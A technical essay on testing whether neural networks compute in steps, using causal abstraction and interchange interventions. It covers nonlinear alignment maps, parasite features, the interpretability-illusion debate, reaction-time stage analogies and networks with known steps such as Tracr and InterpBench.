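The rotation that DAS learns is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that describes the same state in different coordinates. In general, the swap is

h(new) = φ⁻¹[ φ(h(base)), with the coordinates for P taken from φ(h(source)) ].

The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

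1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer erases information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state from which the rest of the network would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
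5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random real-valued weights. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but tokens that a model can never output seem to be rare in practice.

The task of adding three numbers shows how the proof works. It has 1,000 inputs, so the network has 1,000 natural states at a given layer. Let φ describe each state by two coordinates, one for P and one left over, and let each coordinate contain a serial number that identifies the whole input. Suppose (2, 3, 4) has the number 17 and (5, 1, 6) has the number 402. We can look up X + Y from either serial number, so the coordinate for P is enough to determine P.

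Swapping P from (5, 1, 6) into (2, 3, 4) gives the pair (402, 17). No input produces this pair, so the researcher can choose which network state it stands for. The algorithm predicts 10, so the researcher picks an unused state from which the network outputs 10. Each of the 999,000 possible mixed pairs needs its own state, but infinitely many states lead to each answer. Once φ covers all the pairs, every swap gives the predicted answer.

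φ is effectively a lookup table that the researcher filled in by running the algorithm. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to output each number. The same construction works for an algorithm that adds Y and Z first, so a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence about the order of the steps.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a search would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. Their most flexible maps were neural networks in which every layer can be inverted exactly.

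They first returned to the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the scores for the two intermediate comparisons fell substantially in the third and last layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the flexible maps, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers of the same network, and the apparent boundary between the steps disappeared. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80%.

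The second task was completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but using the flexible maps, the researchers found perfect alignments in untrained versions of all four.

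An untrained model can pass the test because its random weights scramble the input but preserve its information. The map, trained on a million swaps, can learn to recognise the order of the names and choose states that produce the right output. These models could not solve the task on their own, so the theorem's fifth assumption is not necessary in practice.

The method also had practical limits. When the algorithm's intermediate variable was the identity of the first object in the equality task, every type of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing. A flexible map trained on 1.28 million swaps did not exceed 55% even on those swaps. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, so it could memorise a small table but not the large one that the proof would require.

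### A neuron with no effect

Returning to linear maps would rule out arbitrary lookup tables, but in *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that linear maps can also create a variable that the network doesn't use. Their example is a language model that matches verbs to the number of the subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They imagine adding one neuron, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

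Now take the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb. Write the relevant part of the state as (gender neuron, number direction), and let the model choose "is" when the second value is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" might then be (−1, −1) and "the woman" (1, −1), both followed by "is". A linear map that swaps one coordinate changes the state as follows:

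h(new) = h(base) + ⟨r, h(source) − h(base)⟩ w.

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it changes the state. Angle brackets denote the dot product. In a rotation, r and w must be the same, but in a general linear map they only need to satisfy ⟨r, w⟩ = 1.

If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the map measures gender and changes both gender and number. Copying from "the woman" into "the man" gives

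(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1),

so the verb changes to "are". Copying from "the man" into "the woman" gives (−1, −3), and the verb remains "is". If both subjects have the same gender, nothing changes. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron still has no outgoing connections.

The paper calls this a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which can change the output. A rotation can sometimes do the same. In this example, rotating by 45° transfers only half the difference and moves "the man" to (0, 0), on the boundary between the verb forms. If the neuron stored gender as −3 and +3 instead, the swap would reach (0, 2), and the model would output "are".

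The theorem for linear maps gives conditions under which this always works. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and the map converts each unit of difference between inputs into λ units of steering. The conditions are

2dλ > m + t and sλ < g.

The two groups lie at least 2d apart, and s is the largest difference within a group. Along the steering direction, m is the largest distance of any natural state from zero, t is the threshold beyond which the output is settled, and g is the smallest distance of any natural state from t. The first condition ensures that a swap between groups changes the output, and the second ensures that a swap within a group does not. A suitable λ exists if the groups are far apart and each is compact, whether or not the network connects the two directions.

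### Gender, verbs and carried ones

*Parasite Features* reports that such directions also exist in real models, without any added neuron. The researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map of two of the new coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones.

Using the more flexible map to swap the supposed gender variable at the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B made the predicted verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form. With an ordinary rotation, the factor was about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 with either map, so the extra flexibility was not always necessary. For comparison, swapping the subject's actual grammatical number in Pythia-1B changed the ratio by a factor of about 74.

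The second task tests a plausible step, whereas no researcher would seriously propose that gender determines verb number. In the school method of addition, you carry a 1 in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable, copying its value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well at layer 20.

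The researchers then trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. A carry adds 10, so it would not change an answer by 3 or 7. Yet for every amount from 1 to 9, they found a map that was at least 96.6% accurate. This shows that the search would have found a map for 10 whether or not the model used a carry, though it does not prove that the map for 10 is parasitic too.

Removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained the supposed carry reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden a larger loss. They also moved states to many points in the subspace. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the model's answers changed along the other. In a similar map for genuine number agreement, singular and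 plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the search found a carry that Llama uses at that layer. The model could still represent a carry in a nonlinear form or somewhere else. The definition of a parasite also requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the network, a condition the paper defines only informally. This condition is easy to accept for gender and verb number, but harder to establish for two parts of the same calculation.

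### The dispute over illusions

Researchers had debated a similar problem since 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The third unit transmits the input. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third unit changes the output to 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units also does this, because the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap turns differences in the disconnected unit into activity in the dormant one, which creates a route that the network doesn't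 normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found what they considered the same illusion in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, they looked for a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found to be unimportant for the task. At least three quarters of this MLP's dimensions have no effect on its output, so it can contain many disconnected directions. The table shows how much swaps reduced the right name's lead in logits, and how often they changed the answer. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

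| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A single direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream remained effective, so the researchers think it genuinely represents the name's position.

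Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a network's genuine representations need not be at right angles to the directions that later parts of the network ignore. In the tiny network, the states vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first unit. They also applied the test to the third unit, which both sides consider genuine. When they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this unit too.

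This counterexample depends on the length of the vector used in the test. Wu and colleagues used the remaining part of the direction at its original length, which is less than 1, whereas a normal swap uses a direction of length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the supposed illusion. Both directions then pass the test, so this network is too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

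The two sides also disagreed about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues considered 4.2% a failure to find any structure and objected to measuring changes in the lead. A swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves that name's lead but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues preferred this measure because several components often share a task. Three components that each reduce the lead by half could together change the answer.

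In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction may not work for any other pair, and that the experiment tests only whether a swap can transfer the source's answer.

Whether a network computes in steps depends on what it does on ordinary inputs, so a direction that becomes active only during a swap cannot be one of those steps, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for it. *Parasite Features* treats these illusions as a special case of parasites. A parasite can also combine two directions that are both active in normal use, and checking for disconnected or dormant parts would not be enough to find it.

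### Separate stages in reaction times

Psychologists had debated a similar inference decades earlier. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969), Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method for finding stages of thought from reaction times. In his experiments, people memorised a few digits and then decided whether a new digit was among them. Blurring the new digit slows the response, and so does lengthening the list. Suppose recognising the digit and searching the list are separate stages, and the second starts only when the first has finished. If blurring slows only the first stage and a longer list slows only the second, the delay from both together should equal the sum of their separate delays. If two changes affect the same stage, their combined effect will usually differ from the sum.

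Sternberg found additive delays for most pairs of manipulations he tested and inferred a series of stages. But additive delays, like a high IIA, show only that the results match a stepwise model's predictions, and other models may predict the same results.

James McClelland described one in *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979). In his cascade model, all processes run at the same time, and each continuously passes its current output to the next. The activation a(i) of process i approaches that of the process before it at the rate k(i):

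da(i)/dt = k(i) × [a(i−1) − a(i)].

The person responds when the last process reaches a threshold. No process has to finish before the next one starts.

The delays are still nearly additive if one process is clearly the slowest. Let k be its rate and c the threshold as a share of the final activation. The response time is then close to

t ≈ (1/k) × [ −ln(1 − c) − Σ ln(1 − k/k(j)) ],

where the sum runs over the faster processes j. Each faster process has its own term, so slowing two of them adds two separate delays.

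As an example, take three processes with time constants (1/k) of 200, 50 and 40 milliseconds and a threshold of 90%. Doubling the time constants of the two faster processes gives these response times in milliseconds, calculated from the full equations:

| | Second process at 50 | Second process at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Third process at 40** | 563 | 638 |
| **Third process at 80** | 619 | 693 |

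Strictly additive delays would give 694 in the last cell instead of 693. No ordinary reaction-time experiment could detect a difference this small, so the delays would look additive even though this model has no separate stages in Sternberg's sense.

Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney made a similar argument in *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages* (2011). They studied the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and respond more slowly if the word names a different colour. Experiments had found that the delay from this conflict and the delay from a pale colour were additive. Stafford and Gurney reproduced the result in two existing models, a neural network and a model that accumulates evidence up to a threshold. Neither model has separate stages for colour intensity and conflict.

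Jeff Miller's *Discrete and Continuous Models of Human Information Processing* (1988) distinguishes three properties that "discrete" can refer to. A process's codes are discrete if it represents its result as one of a few distinct values. Its transformation is discrete if it produces the result in a single jump rather than gradually. Its transmission is discrete if it passes the result on only once the result is complete. A process can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a process that recognizes letters could accumulate evidence gradually but pass nothing on until it had identified a letter.

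The distinction also applies to P. The question about codes is whether P is 5 or a weighted mixture of 5 and 6, the question about transformation is whether P forms within one layer or over several, and the question about transmission is whether later layers use P before it is complete. Additive delays are mainly evidence about transmission. A high IIA is not specific evidence about any of the three, since later layers could already use a partly formed P, and a swap that copies a mixture can still produce the predicted top answer.

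Sternberg replied to his critics in *The Meaning of Additive Reaction-Time Effects* (2013). He argued that additive delays support a theory of stages but were never meant to prove it. An alternative model that also produces additive delays does not remove this support, especially if it does so only under particular conditions. In the cascade model, for example, the delays interact instead of adding if one of the manipulations slows the slowest process.

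Defenders of the method also looked for predictions that differ between the theories. If the durations of separate stages are independent, the effects on the variance of reaction times should also be additive. Seth Roberts and Sternberg (1993) tested this kind of prediction on whole distributions of reaction times. Their data supported separate stages over the version of the cascade model they examined. The full distribution may therefore distinguish theories that fit the same average, just as a network's full output can distinguish hypotheses with the same IIA.

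### Safeguards for a high score

The most common precaution is to restrict the alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is good reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and suggest examining how the score changes with complexity. In Pythia-410M, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score improved at roughly the time the model learned the task. They are inclined to trust the linear map more, but say they can't formally justify this. Even slightly relaxing the restriction requires separate checks, since slightly extended rotations succeeded at finding a carry.

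Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but only if those inputs differ in the features the map could memorise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model it remained perfect, and a linear map still scored reasonably well. Splitting the data by sentence had not revealed the memorisation, because the same names appeared in the training and test sets.

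Testing on new inputs is less useful for detecting parasites, because a parasite can generalise. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map still worked when all the topic words and adjectives were new, and made the predicted label about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

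Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. If the search also reaches 100% there, the trained network's score is not evidence that training created the variable. But a low score on the untrained network doesn't rule out a parasite, because a parasite depends on a direction that steers the output, such as one for verb number, and the network may acquire that direction only through training.

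A better control for parasites is to search the trained network for a connection that should not exist, as the experiments with gender and with changes of 1 to 9 did. If the search finds the implausible connection as easily as the proposed one, its success is weak evidence for either. Researchers can also check whether ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs, and whether removing the subspace does more harm than removing a random one of the same size. Networks built with known steps allow a more direct check because researchers know in advance what a search should find.

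## Telling a wrong algorithm, a wrong location and an absence of steps apart

A swap test of P = X + Y assumes that the network computes in steps, that its steps are those of the written algorithm, that P is at the location chosen for the swap, and that the swap changes P without disturbing anything else. If the test fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the score doesn't show which.

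A tiny network from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. One neuron holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the other holds 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1, which is correct for all four input combinations.

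Suppose a researcher assigns the first input to the first neuron and the second input to the second neuron. Copying the first neuron's value from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. A neuron with no effect would score 75%.

Only the alignment is wrong, although the score makes the algorithm look wrong. Each neuron contains a trace of the other input. If the researcher first solves for the two inputs and then swaps the recovered value, every swap succeeds. The failed swaps also put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs, where the neurons' values add up to 0, 0.5, 0.55 or 1.05.

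In larger networks nobody can check the arithmetic by hand. Researchers can instead run the same test on networks whose steps they already know.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. Some operations transform each value separately, as an MLP does. Others select which positions each position reads from and average the values there, as an attention head does.

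Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without training. It first works out which operations depend on which and what values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or attention head for each operation from a library of hand-made parts. It puts operations that depend on one another in successive layers, while independent ones can share a layer. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.

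One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. An intermediate variable marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, so for "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If a swap sets the third mark to 1, the output should become 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The compiled network gives this result almost exactly, because the attention head that computes the fractions reads only the single direction that holds the marks.

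Swaps along that direction therefore have an IIA of 1 between the layer that writes the marks and the layer that reads them. In later layers the swaps have no effect, although the marks can still be decoded there because Tracr never reuses a variable's directions. So even a step that the network implements perfectly can score highly in only a small part of the network.

Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, without changing the other weights. A compressed sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original program stored each number's target position using a separate direction for each possible position, while the compressed version apparently stored it as a single number on a scale. A researcher who tested only the original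 directions might conclude that the step was missing, when only its encoding had changed.

Compiled networks are easier to analyse than trained ones because most of their weights are zero, their attention is all or nothing, and they can't represent a computation that makes some answers more probable than others. Lindner and colleagues call tests on them a minimum bar. A search that misses a known step in a compiled network is faulty, but one that finds it may still fail on a language model.

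### Networks trained to contain the steps

Interchange intervention training produces known steps by a different route. The researchers choose a location for each variable before training. They then perform the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and adjust the network's weights to reduce

loss = Σ Loss[ N(b; L ← s), A(b; P ← s) ],

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and the symbols are those in the definition of IIA. Unlike DAS, this method keeps the location fixed and changes the weights. In the AND network, a single update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

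Geiger and colleagues tried the method on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test grids contained digits in places where they had never appeared in training. The table gives the IIA for the variables that hold the recognised digits.

| Training | IIA on training grids | IIA on test grids | Correct answers on test grids |
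|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| With swaps | 99.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| With swaps and training to make the digits decodable | 99.1% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

Genuine steps therefore scored about 95% to 97% on new combinations. Ordinary training produced 88.8% on familiar grids, but the network had not learned a rule that worked on other grids. The location mattered too. The researchers had to match each digit with the part of an early layer directly above it, and layers closer to the output didn't work.

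Results on their other two tasks were less uniform. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are related, swaps during training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Extra training examples without swaps also gave perfect answers, but a very low IIA. In a navigation task, even the best version had an IIA of only 8% to 75% on four kinds of new problem. A network trained to follow the steps may not follow them on new kinds of input, so a low IIA on unusual inputs doesn't mean that the network lacks the steps on familiar ones.

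This kind of training never swaps the parts of the network that correspond to no variable. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that such parts often influenced the answer even in networks with an IIA of 100%. A network can therefore have a perfect IIA and still use a route that bypasses the variable. The researchers added a requirement that the network still give the right answer when any of these unassigned parts is swapped. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way, of which 85 imitate Tracr programs and one performs a simplified version of the task with Mary and John.

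The main InterpBench networks passed both tests on every held-out example. But when Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them, some affected the output. These parts may make a constant contribution that swaps don't reveal, or setting them to zero may be too crude a test.

InterpBench networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more than compiled ones do, in the distribution of their weights and in how they respond when components are removed, but each performs only one small task. Gupta and colleagues also found that the networks' gradients were very small, which may explain why some gradient-based search methods did poorly on them. DAS also learns by gradient descent, so if it fails on these networks, small gradients could be the cause.

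Ordinary training can also produce steps that researchers can find. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a recurrent network to add two four-bit numbers. The network reads one pair of bits at a time from right to left, so any information about a carry has to pass through its 16-number state. DAS found the three internal carries with an average IIA of 0.991. A general inability to find carries therefore can't explain why ordinary rotations failed to find one in Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama is much larger and harder to search.

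### What each outcome counts against

If the search is calibrated, the kind of failure suggests which claim is wrong. For each kind of failure, the table lists the most plausible alternative explanation and a control that can rule it out.

| Outcome | Claim it counts against | Rival explanation to exclude | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low IIA at every site | The network computes this variable | The search is too weak, or the network follows other steps | Run the search on a network known to contain the variable, then test rival stepwise algorithms and a larger subspace |
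| Slow rise across layers | A sharp boundary between steps | Each input has a sharp boundary at its own layer | Follow individual pairs of inputs from layer to layer |
| Success only when several sites are swapped together | Few variables, each complete at one point | The swap carries the separate inputs, or one site was too small | Compare a site spread over layers with a single site of equal size, and try to change X without Y |
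| Probability split between two answers | One settled value | A definite value has a second route beside it | Block the second route, and compare sources with the same top value but different runners-up |
| A later result usable before an earlier one | A fixed order | The network follows a different order, or guesses the answer | Change the earlier result and see whether the later one follows; test an algorithm with the other order |
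| Success on one group of inputs | The same steps for every input | The location is inert, or the group is a product of selection | Use new inputs whose swaps should change the answer, and report a confidence interval |

The first row requires a positive control before any other test. If the search can't find X + Y in a network trained to contain it, a low score elsewhere means little. If it can, the algorithm should be checked next, by testing competing hypotheses on exactly the same swaps. Asiaee recommends scoring the difference between two hypotheses on each swap, since this is often less noisy than comparing two separate averages. In one comparison of simplified image classifiers, the estimated difference was 0.033. A simple error bound of ±0.067 was too wide to show which was better, but a bound that accounted for the small variation in the results, ±0.016, was narrow enough.

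Networks with known steps can also help when a researcher has several algorithms in mind. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 network variants of each program and measured how interchangeable the variants' internal states were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. Researchers could compare a trained network with both families this way before anyone writes down its exact steps. But Sun and Toneva point out that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms, so even a clear match may not single out one program.

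### Several sites, and how many swaps are enough

If a variable is spread over several positions in a single layer, a researcher can in principle still find it by searching all positions together, because later layers get all their information about the input from that layer. But if the variable P is spread over several layers, the network may start using an early version of P before completing it. In that case, no single layer contains a complete P that the network has not yet started to use.

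Chang and colleagues' method can build a swap for such a case. The experimenter first records how swapping each candidate site changes the output over many pairs of inputs, and compares these changes with those the algorithm predicts for each variable. Optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, then assigns each variable a weighted set of sites. The experimenter applies the swaps in layer order, so each later swap acts on a run that the earlier ones have altered.

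They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with multiple-choice questions about colours. One hypothesised variable is the position of the right option. In one run, the method combined 705 dimensions from five layers. When restricted to a single layer, it needed only 141 in the same run. The average IIA over five runs was 0.764 either way, so the extra layers didn't help. DAS, which searched each layer separately, reached 0.922, using 32 dimensions of one layer in that same run. A successful multi-layer swap is therefore weak evidence that a variable is spread across layers unless the best single-layer swaps have failed.

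Chang and colleagues also report separate scores for swaps that should change the variable and swaps that should leave it alone. Separate scores make an inert location easy to identify. In the addition task, such a location would score 100% on pairs with equal X + Y and 0% on all others, a difference that would not be visible in a single average.

Some outcomes are also simply uncertain. With 1,000 random swaps fixed in advance, the simplest 95% interval for IIA is ±0.043. But researchers often check the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing. Asiaee gives an interval that stays valid however often they look:

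b(n) = √( ln(2/δ(n)) / 2n ), where δ(n) = 6δ/(π²n²).

With δ = 0.05, this gives ±0.095 after 1,000 swaps, more than twice as wide. A more elaborate version, which narrows when results vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in many of Asiaee's tests. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, provided they give those swaps less weight in the average.

### A failed test of X + Y

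Pîslar and colleagues' test of X + Y in GPT-2 small is a suitable case because it failed only partly, with middling scores that changed gradually from layer to layer.

A weak search is unlikely to explain the result, because the same search found the separate numbers in the early layers and the total at the end. A stricter control would use interchange intervention training to make another copy of GPT-2 small represent X + Y at layer 7, and then check whether DAS finds it.

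A wrong location is also an unlikely explanation, at least within a layer. The search covered every position, and larger subspaces made little difference. A network could divide X + Y into a last digit and an approximate size, but a subspace that contained both would still pass as X + Y. The variable could still be encoded nonlinearly or spread over several layers, which the search didn't cover.

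The rival partial sums, Y + Z and X + Z, scored lower. Chance is not a serious explanation either. At layer 7, the evaluation graph contains every possible pair of different inputs, so there is no sampling error, and picking the best of many alignments could only make a score too high.

The result therefore fits the "slow rise" row. Unless the encoding is nonlinear, the hypothesis "add X and Y by layer 7, then add Z" does not describe this network on all inputs. But the network may still add X and Y first on some inputs, and the result does not rule out a fixed order within each run.

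An experimenter would need the full output probabilities for individual swaps to tell whether each input has its own boundary or every run contains a mixture. If most swaps divided the probability between 9 and 10, the next step would be to block the paths by which X and Y could bypass P. A split that remained would favour a graded value. Swapping layers 5 to 9 together could test whether the network uses P before completing it. Until then, the only part of the stepwise assumption shown to have failed is the sharp boundary shared by all inputs, and the existing test can't settle the rest.

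### Writing hypotheses without a fixed sequence

A researcher who gets such a result can, for example, merge steps and claim less. Geiger and colleagues had an algorithm that compares two sentences phrase by phrase. In their experiments with BERT, they kept only one of its variables, the relation between the two verb phrases, and left everything before and after it unspecified. Such a hypothesis doesn't specify the order of the smaller steps, but an experiment can still refute it.

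Variables can also hold real numbers, like the target position in the compressed sorting program, or distributions, like belief states. Swaps at partial strength can test both kinds of variable.

A RASP program doesn't have to go through the input in the order a person would. To sort 7, 2, 5, it counts for every number at once how many others are smaller, which gives 2, 0 and 1. It then puts each number at the position equal to its count, with positions starting from 0. This takes two rounds of attention however long the list is. Bubble sort would first produce the list 2, 7, 5, which the RASP program never does.

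Parallel programs can fail tests just as sequential ones can, and a single swap could distinguish the two hypotheses. A person might compute the fractions for "xacx" with a running count of x's: 1, 1, 1, 2. Raising the third count to 2 would also raise the fourth to 3, changing the last fraction from 1/2 to 3/4. In the RASP program, the fourth position ignores the third position's result and reads the marks directly, so changing the third fraction should leave the fourth at 1/2.

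RASP removes only part of the stepwise assumption. Each variable still has one value per position, and operations that depend on one another still follow a fixed order through the layers. The language has no loops whose length depends on the input, and Weiss and colleagues limit it to tasks for which people can write a solution. It would be a poor choice for describing a network that weighs several candidate answers.

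Trained networks sometimes resemble RASP programs. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer to reproduce both the answers and the attention patterns of one program, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. This shows that a transformer can learn the program when it is trained to do so. They also compared programs with networks trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the attention patterns matched to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string.

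*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, which is initially very large, and then uses interventions to find a small part that is sufficient. For small transformers that generalized to inputs longer than those in training, the resulting program was often simple and readable. The method does not require guessing the algorithm beforehand, but it can only find programs that RASP can express.

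### Whether a flexible hypothesis can still fail

Defenders of causal abstraction can fairly say that the theory allows all of these hypotheses. In their view, a failed test of P = X + Y counts against the researcher's causal model but not against the framework. The objection is that a researcher who may keep adding variables, groups of inputs and possible values will eventually find a model that fits any network, and the fit would then reflect this freedom more than it reflects the network.

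How serious this is depends on how many alternatives the researcher can choose from. If each of three ranges of X receives one of the seven algorithms for the addition task, there are 12,348 hypotheses, from 36 ways to choose the ranges and 343 ways to assign the algorithms. If each of the 1,000 inputs may receive any algorithm, there are 7¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 846 digits. If every hypothesis makes a prediction for every swap, then by the simple bound in Asiaee's paper, about 2,600 random swaps are enough to estimate all the scores in the first set to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. By the same bound, the second set would need about 390,000, and the task has only a million possible swaps.

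Pîslar and colleagues' strength measure addresses only part of the problem, because it doesn't reflect how freely the researcher could assign inputs to algorithms. A grouping chosen after seeing the results of the swaps can have full strength and still predict nothing new.

The objection is much weaker when researchers fix the flexible parts of a hypothesis before the experiment. Once they have specified how a distribution leads to an output, most possible outputs would contradict the hypothesis. The same is true of a RASP program written before the experiment, so neither kind of hypothesis is automatically easier to satisfy than P = X + Y.

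Networks with known steps can also serve as negative controls. A researcher who proposes a flexible hypothesis about addition could train one network to add Y and Z first and another to add X and Y first, then run the full procedure on both, including any grouping of inputs. If the hypothesis "X and Y first, on most inputs" does equally well on both, its success on GPT-2 small is not evidence for that order. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks would allow the same check for sorting and counting.
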